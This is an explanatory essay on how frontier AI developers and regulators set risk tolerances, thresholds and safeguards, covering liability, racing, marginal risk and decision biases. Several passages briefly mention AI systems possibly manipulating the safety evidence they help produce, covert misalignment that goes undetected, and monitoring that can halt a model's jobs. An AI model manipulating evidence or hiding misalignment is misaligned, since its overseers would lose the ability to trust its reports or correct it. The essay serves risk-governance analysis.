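Staff cannot observe a yearly chance of 1 in a million, so they need something they can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from the limit to such a measure. It calls the limit a *risk tolerance*, ideally stated as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, it proposes attaching a probability to a described event, such as a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone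 to damage critical infrastructure.

The company then chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* tracks the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* tracks how well the safeguards work, such as how many users get past them each month. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, must have a certain level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent.

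Any two of the limit, the danger and the safeguards determine the third. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million and a model's test score implies a starting chance of 1 in 1,000. The safeguards must then stop 999 of every 1,000 failures. If a new model's score implies a starting chance of 1 in 100, they must stop 9,999 of every 10,000, and the yearly cost rises from $138 million to $184 million. Campos and colleagues say a company that cannot achieve this must stop development until it can.

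The weak point is converting a test score into a probability. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts, for instance, which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malicious software in a large company by 10 percentage points. They acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish. Once a model is sufficiently capable, tests can no longer show that it is unable to do harm, so the company needs positive evidence that it won't. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no method could yet give strong assurance of this for language models.

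Some safeguards already have measurable targets. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it trains models without internet access and can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35-second figure would work as a control indicator if someone had calculated how much harm a model could do in that time.

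### What the companies count as enough

The four developers all decide when to require protection based on a model's abilities, or on what those abilities would enable. None of the framework versions described below gives a maximum probability of harm.

| Developer and version | What triggers more protection | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One of four thresholds, covering basic and novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research | A "strong argument" about who will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
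| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks or AI research | A documented case that safeguards have brought the risk down to an acceptable level |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would significantly help with, or uniquely enable, a catastrophic scenario | Measures that reduce the risk to "moderate" |

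OpenAI's two risk levels differ in when safeguards must be ready. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025) and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new pathways to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction.

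Reaching that level requires stronger safeguards but does not settle how strong they must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* lists the kinds of safeguards the company expects to need and says it will confirm that they are sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework as very unclear about how much assurance would suffice for either misuse or misalignment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent and that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

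Anthropic used to promise something closer to a limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy did not define "acceptable" with a number, but required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for each level of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised from the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

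Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced the fixed lists of controls for future models with a requirement for a *strong argument*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the lists proved too rigid and that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. The argument must establish more as models become more capable. For a model that could help people with basic training make known weapons, the developer must argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Once AI can automate research, the argument must also cover teams backed by powerful states and malicious employees with the highest level of access. By then, AI systems may have produced much of the evidence, so the developer must consider whether they manipulated it.

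The company's experience with biology helps explain the change. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Under a fixed limit, a company in this position would have to decide who bears the burden of proof, while the strong-argument standard puts it on the developer.

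Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it alone, partly because the total risk also depends on other developers. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge. "Significantly more likely" is also ambiguous, because a developer could call the same increase large as a proportion or negligible in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

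Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models on a chain of claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If these phrases mean 20 percent, 5 percent and 60 percent, and the claims are independent, the chance that models have these abilities, are misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 250. Anthropic may mean much smaller probabilities, but readers cannot tell from the words alone whether the risk is within a limit of 1 in a million or thousands of times above it.

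Capability thresholds can be hard to apply too. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI abilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. If a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase. The August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the relevant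 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If expectations count, a company does not have to wait for evidence that arrives too late, but outsiders cannot check forecasts that the company keeps private. The danger is also nearly the same at 1.97 as at 2, so settling which side of the threshold a model falls on does little to establish how much protection it needs.

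### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a first filter, requiring developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* those models may pose. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must write down criteria for accepting each risk, including measurable tiers based mainly on a model's abilities, and allow a margin of safety. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Developers propose the tiers and the margin themselves, and the Code sets no maximum probability of harm.

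California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The invented failure is a hundred times that minimum, but the law sets no limit on how likely such a harm may be.

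New York came closer to setting a standard for acceptable risk. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, much as British courts can decide what is reasonably practicable. Later amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

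These rules require companies to state their criteria and, in California, to follow them, but companies still largely set the criteria themselves. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Code. It applies the relevant parts of the existing Preparedness Framework, so an official judging whether OpenAI has done enough still has to decide what "sufficiently minimize" means.

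## Allowing for harm to others and for what rivals do

The $32.2 million budget in the hypothetical case is based on the whole $100 billion loss, whoever suffers it. A company that considers only its own losses would count a smaller sum. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm, while the developer's losses would be limited to court judgments, lost customers and lost investment.

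### Why a company may stop too early

A court cannot take more than a company has, even if it holds the company responsible for all the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this limit weakens the reason to take precautions. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that costs others $100,000 than one that costs others $30,000, because either would take all they have.

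In the invented case, a company that cares only about its own average losses replaces the $100 billion with the most it can lose.

| Most the company can lose | Yearly spending on protection | Yearly chance of failure left | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $32.2 million | 1 in 5,000 | $20 million |
| $50 billion | $18.3 million | 1 in 2,500 | $40 million |
| $10 billion | nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |

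Spending on protection falls to zero once the most the company can lose drops to $20 billion. A rich company also spends less if it expects to avoid paying for some of the harm. For example, if victims of a cyberattack could prove only half the time which model the attackers had used, a developer with unlimited funds would also stop spending at $18.3 million.

Shavell shows that limited assets also lead companies to take up activities they should avoid altogether. The company with $10 billion at stake expects to lose $10 million a year, so it would launch a product that earned $15 million. But the expected loss to everyone is $100 million, and even with the best protection budget the total cost would be $52.2 million.

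The effect also depends on the kind of precaution, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out. A company that can lose at most $10 billion has no reason of its own to pay for self-insurance that cuts the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion, since it would be bankrupt either way.

Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all absorb a sudden $20 billion claim, but that many start-ups could not. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so a $100 billion loss no longer exceeds what the company is worth on paper. Victims might not be able to collect that much, because much of a young AI company's value lies in its ideas and staff, and staff can leave.

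A company's owners can also lose more than its victims do. If the $100 billion failure would wipe out $500 billion of a company's market value, its owners would want it to spend about $64 million a year, twice the budget that is best for society. Such a loss could follow a public disaster that everyone traced to one developer. The table is a better guide to failures that are hard to trace, to small developers, and to disasters larger than any company's value.

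### What a race adds

Competition can weaken protection even when developers would themselves suffer the full harm of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

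The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and the winner then gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

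*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The next table applies the model's formulas to a race with the greatest enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, meaning that differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
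| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. But more teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 6 and enmity of one half, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

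Knowledge of ability makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. The race in the model is always safest when teams know no one's ability, including their own. But when enmity and the importance of ability are both low, teams that know everyone's ability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Less enmity always lowers the risk. For five teams that know no one's ability, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

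These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in enmity between teams, uncertainty about how safe a project is, and how a race develops over time. Their model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins and that only the winner's safety matters. Real developers release one AI model after another, and a careless company in fourth place can still cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out harm to people outside the race, which would be a further reason for developers to choose too little protection.

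Only some kinds of protection slow a company down, whereas in the model all safety does. A security budget of $32.2 million hardly slows a company that takes in $2.7 billion a month. Delaying a release does slow it, and the earlier estimate of $136 million for a month's delay left out the customers it might permanently lose to a faster rival. Competition should therefore discourage delay much more than it discourages ordinary security work.

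### The marginal-risk argument

A developer in a race can defend weaker protection by arguing that it does little harm by going ahead if its *marginal risk* is small. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk posed by the developer's own systems, whatever others do.

Suppose five companies each face the invented failure independently, with a starting chance of 1 in 1,000. If each spends $32.2 million a year, each reduces its own chance to 2 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 1,000. If each spends only $18.3 million, each company's chance is 4 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one fails is about 2 in 1,000. Any of the five can truthfully say that its smaller budget adds just 2 in 10,000 to the total and that its rivals account for four-fifths of it, but if all five choose the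 smaller budget for that reason, the total doubles.

The argument fails here even for one company on its own. By spending less, the company saves $13.9 million a year but adds $20 million to everyone's expected loss. That added loss is worth preventing even if it is small compared with the total. The rivals' carelessness barely changes either figure, because protection against a company's own failure prevents almost as much harm in a dangerous industry as in a safe one.

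Misuse is different because criminals can choose among models. If they can get help with an attack from four companies' models, a fifth company's safeguards may prevent very little. Safeguards at all five would make a large difference, so a common rule is most useful against misuse. A company cannot claim that its own safeguards make little difference if its model can do something that no rival's model can.

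A third version of the argument concerns pausing. Suppose a careful company has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a severe failure, and four rivals have a 4 in 10,000 chance each. If the careful company stops work and the rivals' risk stays the same, the total falls from 18 to 16 in 10,000. Its absence would cancel that benefit if it raised the rivals' combined risk by an eighth. This could happen if they hire its researchers, win its customers or lose access to its safety research, but a company that relies on this argument should estimate the effect instead of assuming it.

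### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still contained the old promise to keep risks acceptable, an absolute standard with exceptions. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

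Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made rivals' actions central. Anthropic now lists the measures it will take whatever others do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not follow, whereas it now starts with weaker requirements for future models and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place.

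The company's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, also says that some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet meet its highest standard of security against theft, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

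The policy still requires the company to acknowledge in its risk reports when absolute risk is significant, even if the marginal risk is small. When the risk across the industry is high and the company relies partly on the argument that its own marginal risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board must approve.

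Three commitments depend directly on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
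| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Many cases fall under neither of the first two situations. Neither applies if one rival is close behind and careless, even if the rest are careful. The same is true if Anthropic doesn't know how close or careful its rivals are, and it may be unable to tell because companies reveal little about their unreleased models. Once a model meets the automated-research threshold, the duty to delay therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. In other cases, Anthropic is free to pause but promises only to strongly consider it.

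### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, welcomes the change. One complaint about the old policy is that it put Anthropic under enormous pressure to find that no model had crossed any of the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have meant a pause that could last years. Karnofsky thinks the company made reasonable decisions anyway, but he did not want to go on working under that pressure.

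Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. A developer may go a long time without being able to show that its models are either safe or dangerous. If it paused during that time, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Some leading companies would welcome that advantage, so Karnofsky rejects the idea that developers are merely waiting for someone to pause first. A pause could still be right in some circumstances, but Karnofsky does not believe anyone can reliably specify them in advance. Demanding but achievable targets have worked better, such as making models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons.

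Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they already doubted that it would pause. If Anthropic had kept both the promise and the old exception, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new risk reports. But Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added openness. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective, as Anthropic says, the company should press harder for regulation.

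In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, so breaking it makes later agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. If the commitment had always depended on what others did, he argues, Anthropic should have said so prominently from the beginning, which would also have given rivals more reason to join. He adds that the old exception applied when another developer reached a threshold first and Anthropic's added risk was small, whereas now Anthropic may get there first, when its added risk may be large.

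The marginal argument cannot justify the gap Mowshowitz identifies in his last point. The new commitment for a leading developer applies only when its lead is clear, so a company that is first by a few weeks need not delay, even though nobody else's model yet poses the same danger. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is persuasive, but the new policy still leaves a temptation to reach a convenient conclusion, because a company that can justify going ahead by the state of its rivals has a reason to think badly of them.

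### Liability and compulsory insurance

Changing the liability rule can help with companies that are large but could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, and the budgets in the first table assume this rule. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes due care avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely.

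If a court set due care in the invented case at $32.2 million of protection, any company that could lose more than about $37 billion would do best to spend the full amount. The company with $50 billion at stake would raise its budget from $18.3 million to $32.2 million, but the one with $10 billion would still spend nothing. The court would also have to know the right level of protection. Trout notes that courts usually compare a company with the rest of its industry, so if all five developers spend too little, each can cite the others' spending in its defense.

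Another remedy is to require companies to insure against the harm they might do to others, since they have little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily. If the company with $10 billion at stake bought full cover for the $100 billion loss, nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Whether compulsory insurance makes anyone safer depends on what insurers can see. If they can observe a company's precautions and adjust the premium, a fully insured company spends the $32.2 million, because each reduction in risk lowers its premium. If they cannot, Shavell finds that a fully insured company takes no care. In the invented case, compulsory insurance would then lead the company that can lose $50 billion to cut its spending from $18.3 million to nothing, and the chance of failure would rise from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,000.

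*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares requiring companies to buy liability insurance with requiring them to own a certain amount of assets before they may take part. The best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how careful companies are, but can be worse when they cannot. An asset requirement does not weaken precautions, but it shuts out small companies whose products would have been worth the risk.

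AI insurers can check whether a company restricts access to its weights or blocks outgoing traffic, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a model is misaligned. They also have no record of catastrophes to help them estimate how much any precaution reduces the risk. An insurer that cannot distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 5,000 risk cannot reward a developer for reducing the risk from the first level to the second.

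The insurance available is also small. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. If companies had to hold that much on top of their own assets, and insurers priced it perfectly, the company with $10 billion would spend $8.1 million a year on protection instead of nothing, and the one with $50 billion would spend about $25 million.

Trout proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and attacks with biological weapons, which insurers usually exclude. Cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent would not count. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer this much, so Trout would encourage the developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, Trout would compel insurers to share the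 risk. In the invented case, $2 billion of extra cover would leave the $10 billion company spending nothing on protection and raise the other company's protection budget by less than $1 million. Any larger benefit would have to come from inspections, policy conditions and shared research. American nuclear insurers already work partly this way. They employ engineers to inspect power plants and adjust premiums based on the findings.

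Trout gives more weight to the race for customers, overconfident founders and safety research that rivals can copy than to developers' limited assets. A mutual insurer could address the problem of copied research, because its members would share both the cost of the research and the savings.

### Shared standards and regulation

Companies can sometimes gain from a standard that none of them would adopt alone. Suppose each of the five developers can lose $50 billion from its own failure and so accepts a 4 in 10,000 chance of one. Halving that chance would cost a company $13.9 million a year and reduce its expected loss by only $10 million. Now suppose a failure at any one company would also cost each of the others $10 billion, because the public would turn against the whole industry. If all five halve their risk together, each company's expected loss falls by a further $8 million, for a total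 of $18 million, more than the $13.9 million cost.

Each of the five companies would do better still by secretly breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so the standard needs inspection and penalties. The companies have a selfish reason to agree only because a disaster would hurt them too. If it hurt only outsiders, a government would have to impose the standard.

Regulation works even on companies with nothing to lose, because a regulator can require precautions before a company operates. Shavell identifies two weaknesses. The regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring, and a company that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may run risky products that are not worth their total cost. Liability can make the company pay for some of that harm, which is a good reason to combine it with regulation. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge developers'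 safety arguments, and it also wants countries to align their standards so that they don't compete by lowering them.

How much a rule achieves when it doesn't cover every company depends on the danger. If four of the five companies halve their risk from 4 to 2 in 10,000 and the fifth is in a country that refuses to take part, the total chance of an independent failure falls from about 20 to 12 in 10,000, close to the 10 that full coverage would achieve. For misuse, the same rule might achieve almost nothing, because attackers could use the fifth company's model.

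## Biases that make organisations stop too early or too late

A *bias* is an error of judgement that the decision-maker would want to correct on seeing it. A manager who cut the budget to nothing after five years without a disaster would probably reconsider once a colleague had worked out how little that record proves. Risk aversion is not a bias, because two developers with the same estimates can differ in how averse they are to risk, and so choose different budgets, without either making a mistake. In the invented case, the risk-averse owners who would spend $38.7 million a year, instead of the risk-neutral $32.2 million, would make the same choice after reading the calculation.

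A board that still wants to pay ten times as much after reading the calculation may have an unusual attitude to risk rather than be making a mistake. But even a very cautious person can spend too little on protection because they underestimate how much it lowers the risk. *Underestimation of probability modifications* (Etner and Jeleva, 2012) shows that underreacting to a change in probability is generally independent of both risk aversion and prudence.

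### How small probabilities feel

A *probability weighting function* converts a true probability *p* into the weight, *w*(*p*), that a person gives it when deciding. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a widely used formula in 1998:

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^α)

If α is 1, the weight equals the probability. If α is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A typical value is 0.65. For a chance of 1 in 1,000, −ln *p* is about 6.9, which becomes 3.5 when raised to the power 0.65, and exp(−3.5) is about 0.030, so the person acts as if the chance were 3 percent.

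| Change in the chance of failure | True reduction (percentage points) | Felt reduction (percentage points) | Felt reduction as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 15 |
| 2 in 10,000 to zero | 0.02 | 1.8 | 89 |
| 50 percent to 40 percent | 10 | 6.6 | 0.66 |

The first row describes the best budget in the invented case. Protection removes four-fifths of the true risk, but the felt weight falls only from about 0.030 to 0.018, so a manager might complain that the danger seems almost as bad as before. In absolute terms, though, the felt reduction is 15 times the true one, and the absolute reduction determines how much the protection seems to be worth. A developer that weighted probabilities this way, and was otherwise risk-neutral, would spend about $264 million a year, which is eight times the best budget, and the last dollar would prevent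 about a thousandth of a cent of expected loss.

Promises to eliminate a risk are appealing because cutting it from 2 in 10,000 to zero feels more valuable than cutting it from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

Organisations are at risk of underspending when the probability of a failure is moderate. With α at 0.65, people undervalue any small reduction in a chance between about 7 and 83 percent. *When Risk Perception Gets in the Way* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for curves of this shape and concludes that most people do too little to prevent an illness when its chance is between 10 and 80 percent. Emirmahmutoglu, a co-author whose thesis contains the full paper, gives the example of Dutch men, whose chance of dying before 70 rises from about 11 to 27 percent if they smoke.

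A catastrophe rarely has a high probability, but a single stage on the way to it often does. Suppose a safeguard cuts an intruder's chance of getting through one stage from 50 to 40 percent. If nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe also falls by a fifth. A security team that judges the stage by intuition will see a reduction of only about 15 percent, rather than 20.

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, whether the developer spends too much or too little depends on the shape of the curve near zero, which is hard to establish. Baillon and colleagues also study a simpler curve that jumps as soon as the probability is above zero and then rises in a straight line with a slope below 1. People with this curve undervalue every reduction in risk that doesn't eliminate it. With a slope of 0.6, the developer would spend about $22 million, a third too little. Prelec's formula predicts overspending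 partly because its curve is continuous and so must be steep near zero. Experiments with moderate probabilities cannot show which curve is right for very small ones.

*The prevention puzzle* (Bleichrodt, 2022) concludes that insensitivity to probability and *loss aversion* (the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain) both lead to too little prevention. This conclusion fits health risks of moderate probability better than a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 probability that everyone has just read in a report.

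A reviewer can test for this bias by changing the estimated chance tenfold and asking for a new budget. In the invented case, the budget should more than double if the chance rises to 1 in 100, and drop to nothing if it falls to 1 in 10,000. People who give almost the same figure each time are responding to the idea of a catastrophe and ignoring its probability. Baillon and colleagues recommend giving people precise information and stating risks as frequencies, such as "2 in 10,000" instead of "0.02 percent". They cite experiments in which people reasoned better from frequencies, but those experiments tested learning from evidence, not spending on protection. A more direct remedy is to do the calculation before anyone proposes a figure.

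### Some people ignore the risk and others overpay

In an insurance experiment, people facing the same small risk made both errors. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 percent. There, the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. A second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1 percent, and the split remained through 50 rounds.

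*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found the same split with larger sums and much smaller probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the study left the odds vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more.

This seems to contradict Baillon and colleagues, who argue that vague odds make people spend less on prevention. The difference may be that full insurance removes a loss, while prevention only makes it less likely, and people find it harder to value a reduction in risk when they are unsure how large the risk was to begin with. In line with this, *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* cites several studies in which people wanted less insurance when there was a known chance that it would not pay out. Vague warnings about AI could therefore increase demand for a complete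 ban while reducing support for a better filter.

Managers often ignore small chances. For *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira used interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and a survey of about 500 others in North America. About 80 percent of the executives interviewed said they considered only bad outcomes when thinking about risk. They tended to focus on how much they could lose more than on how likely the loss was, and they ignored very unlikely outcomes, however serious. These are managers' own descriptions of how they decide, which may differ from what they do.

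Averaging can hide disagreement within a committee. If half the members want to spend nothing and the other half want to spend $64 million, the average of $32 million is almost exactly right for the invented case, even though every member's figure is far from it. A reviewer should ask members to write down their figures before they discuss them. Another warning sign is a report that dismisses a danger as "remote" or "negligible" without giving a probability.

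### What quiet years teach

Most experiments tell people the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people choose when they have to discover them. They gave 100 Israeli students gambles from a set of six. Half read a description of each gamble. The others saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click showed a random result from that option. They could click for as long as they liked before choosing one option for real money.

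In the choice most like buying protection, students could accept a sure loss of 3 points, which was slightly better on average, or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Among students who read a description of the options, 64 percent chose the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned about the options by clicking. Hertwig and colleagues found the same pattern across the set of choices. People acted as if rare events mattered too much when they read about them and too little when they learned from experience.

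The main reason is that small samples usually contain too few rare events. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, and on average 78 percent of students saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. In one problem, 18 of 25 students never saw a prize that had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing on each click.

Critics replied that the students had not misjudged what they saw and had only been unlucky in their samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters little to a developer guarding against a first catastrophe, because the developer has never seen the rare event and sampling error alone is enough to mislead it.

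If the yearly chance of failure in the invented case is 1 in 1,000, a developer has a 99.5 percent chance of five years without a failure. If the chance is really 1 in 100, five clean years are still 95 percent likely. With the earlier odds of ten to one in favour of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100, five clean years should lower the average estimate only from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,040, and the best budget by about $0.8 million. A manager who proposes a larger cut based on the record alone gives that record too much weight. A sign of this mistake in a written assessment is that it cites the years without an incident but omits how likely such a record would be if the risk were high.

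The best-tested remedy is to state the risk over a longer period. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, gave online participants $95 and a choice between losing $0.45 for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of losing $45. Participants made this choice in each of 15 rounds, and one in 100 played for real money. Half read that the chance of a loss was 1 percent a round, while the rest read the same risk stated as a 26 percent chance of at least one loss over 30 rounds.

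In the first study, with 1,076 participants, the longer period raised the share who chose protection in the first round by about 12 percentage points, from 58 percent. When Chaudhry and colleagues presented the same choice to 2,076 people as flood insurance, the increase was 15 points, but only 6 points among people who lived in flood-prone areas. The effect did not fade as rounds passed without incident, although among people in flood-prone areas it disappeared in the round just after a flood.

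People did not respond consistently to disasters either. In the first study, participants who saw a loss in round 4 were about 7 points less likely to choose protection in the next round, perhaps because they thought another loss was unlikely so soon. Those who saw one in round 11 were about 6 points more likely to choose it. A developer that raises its protection budget after every publicised incident and then gradually cuts it is probably reacting to the latest incident instead of to the risk.

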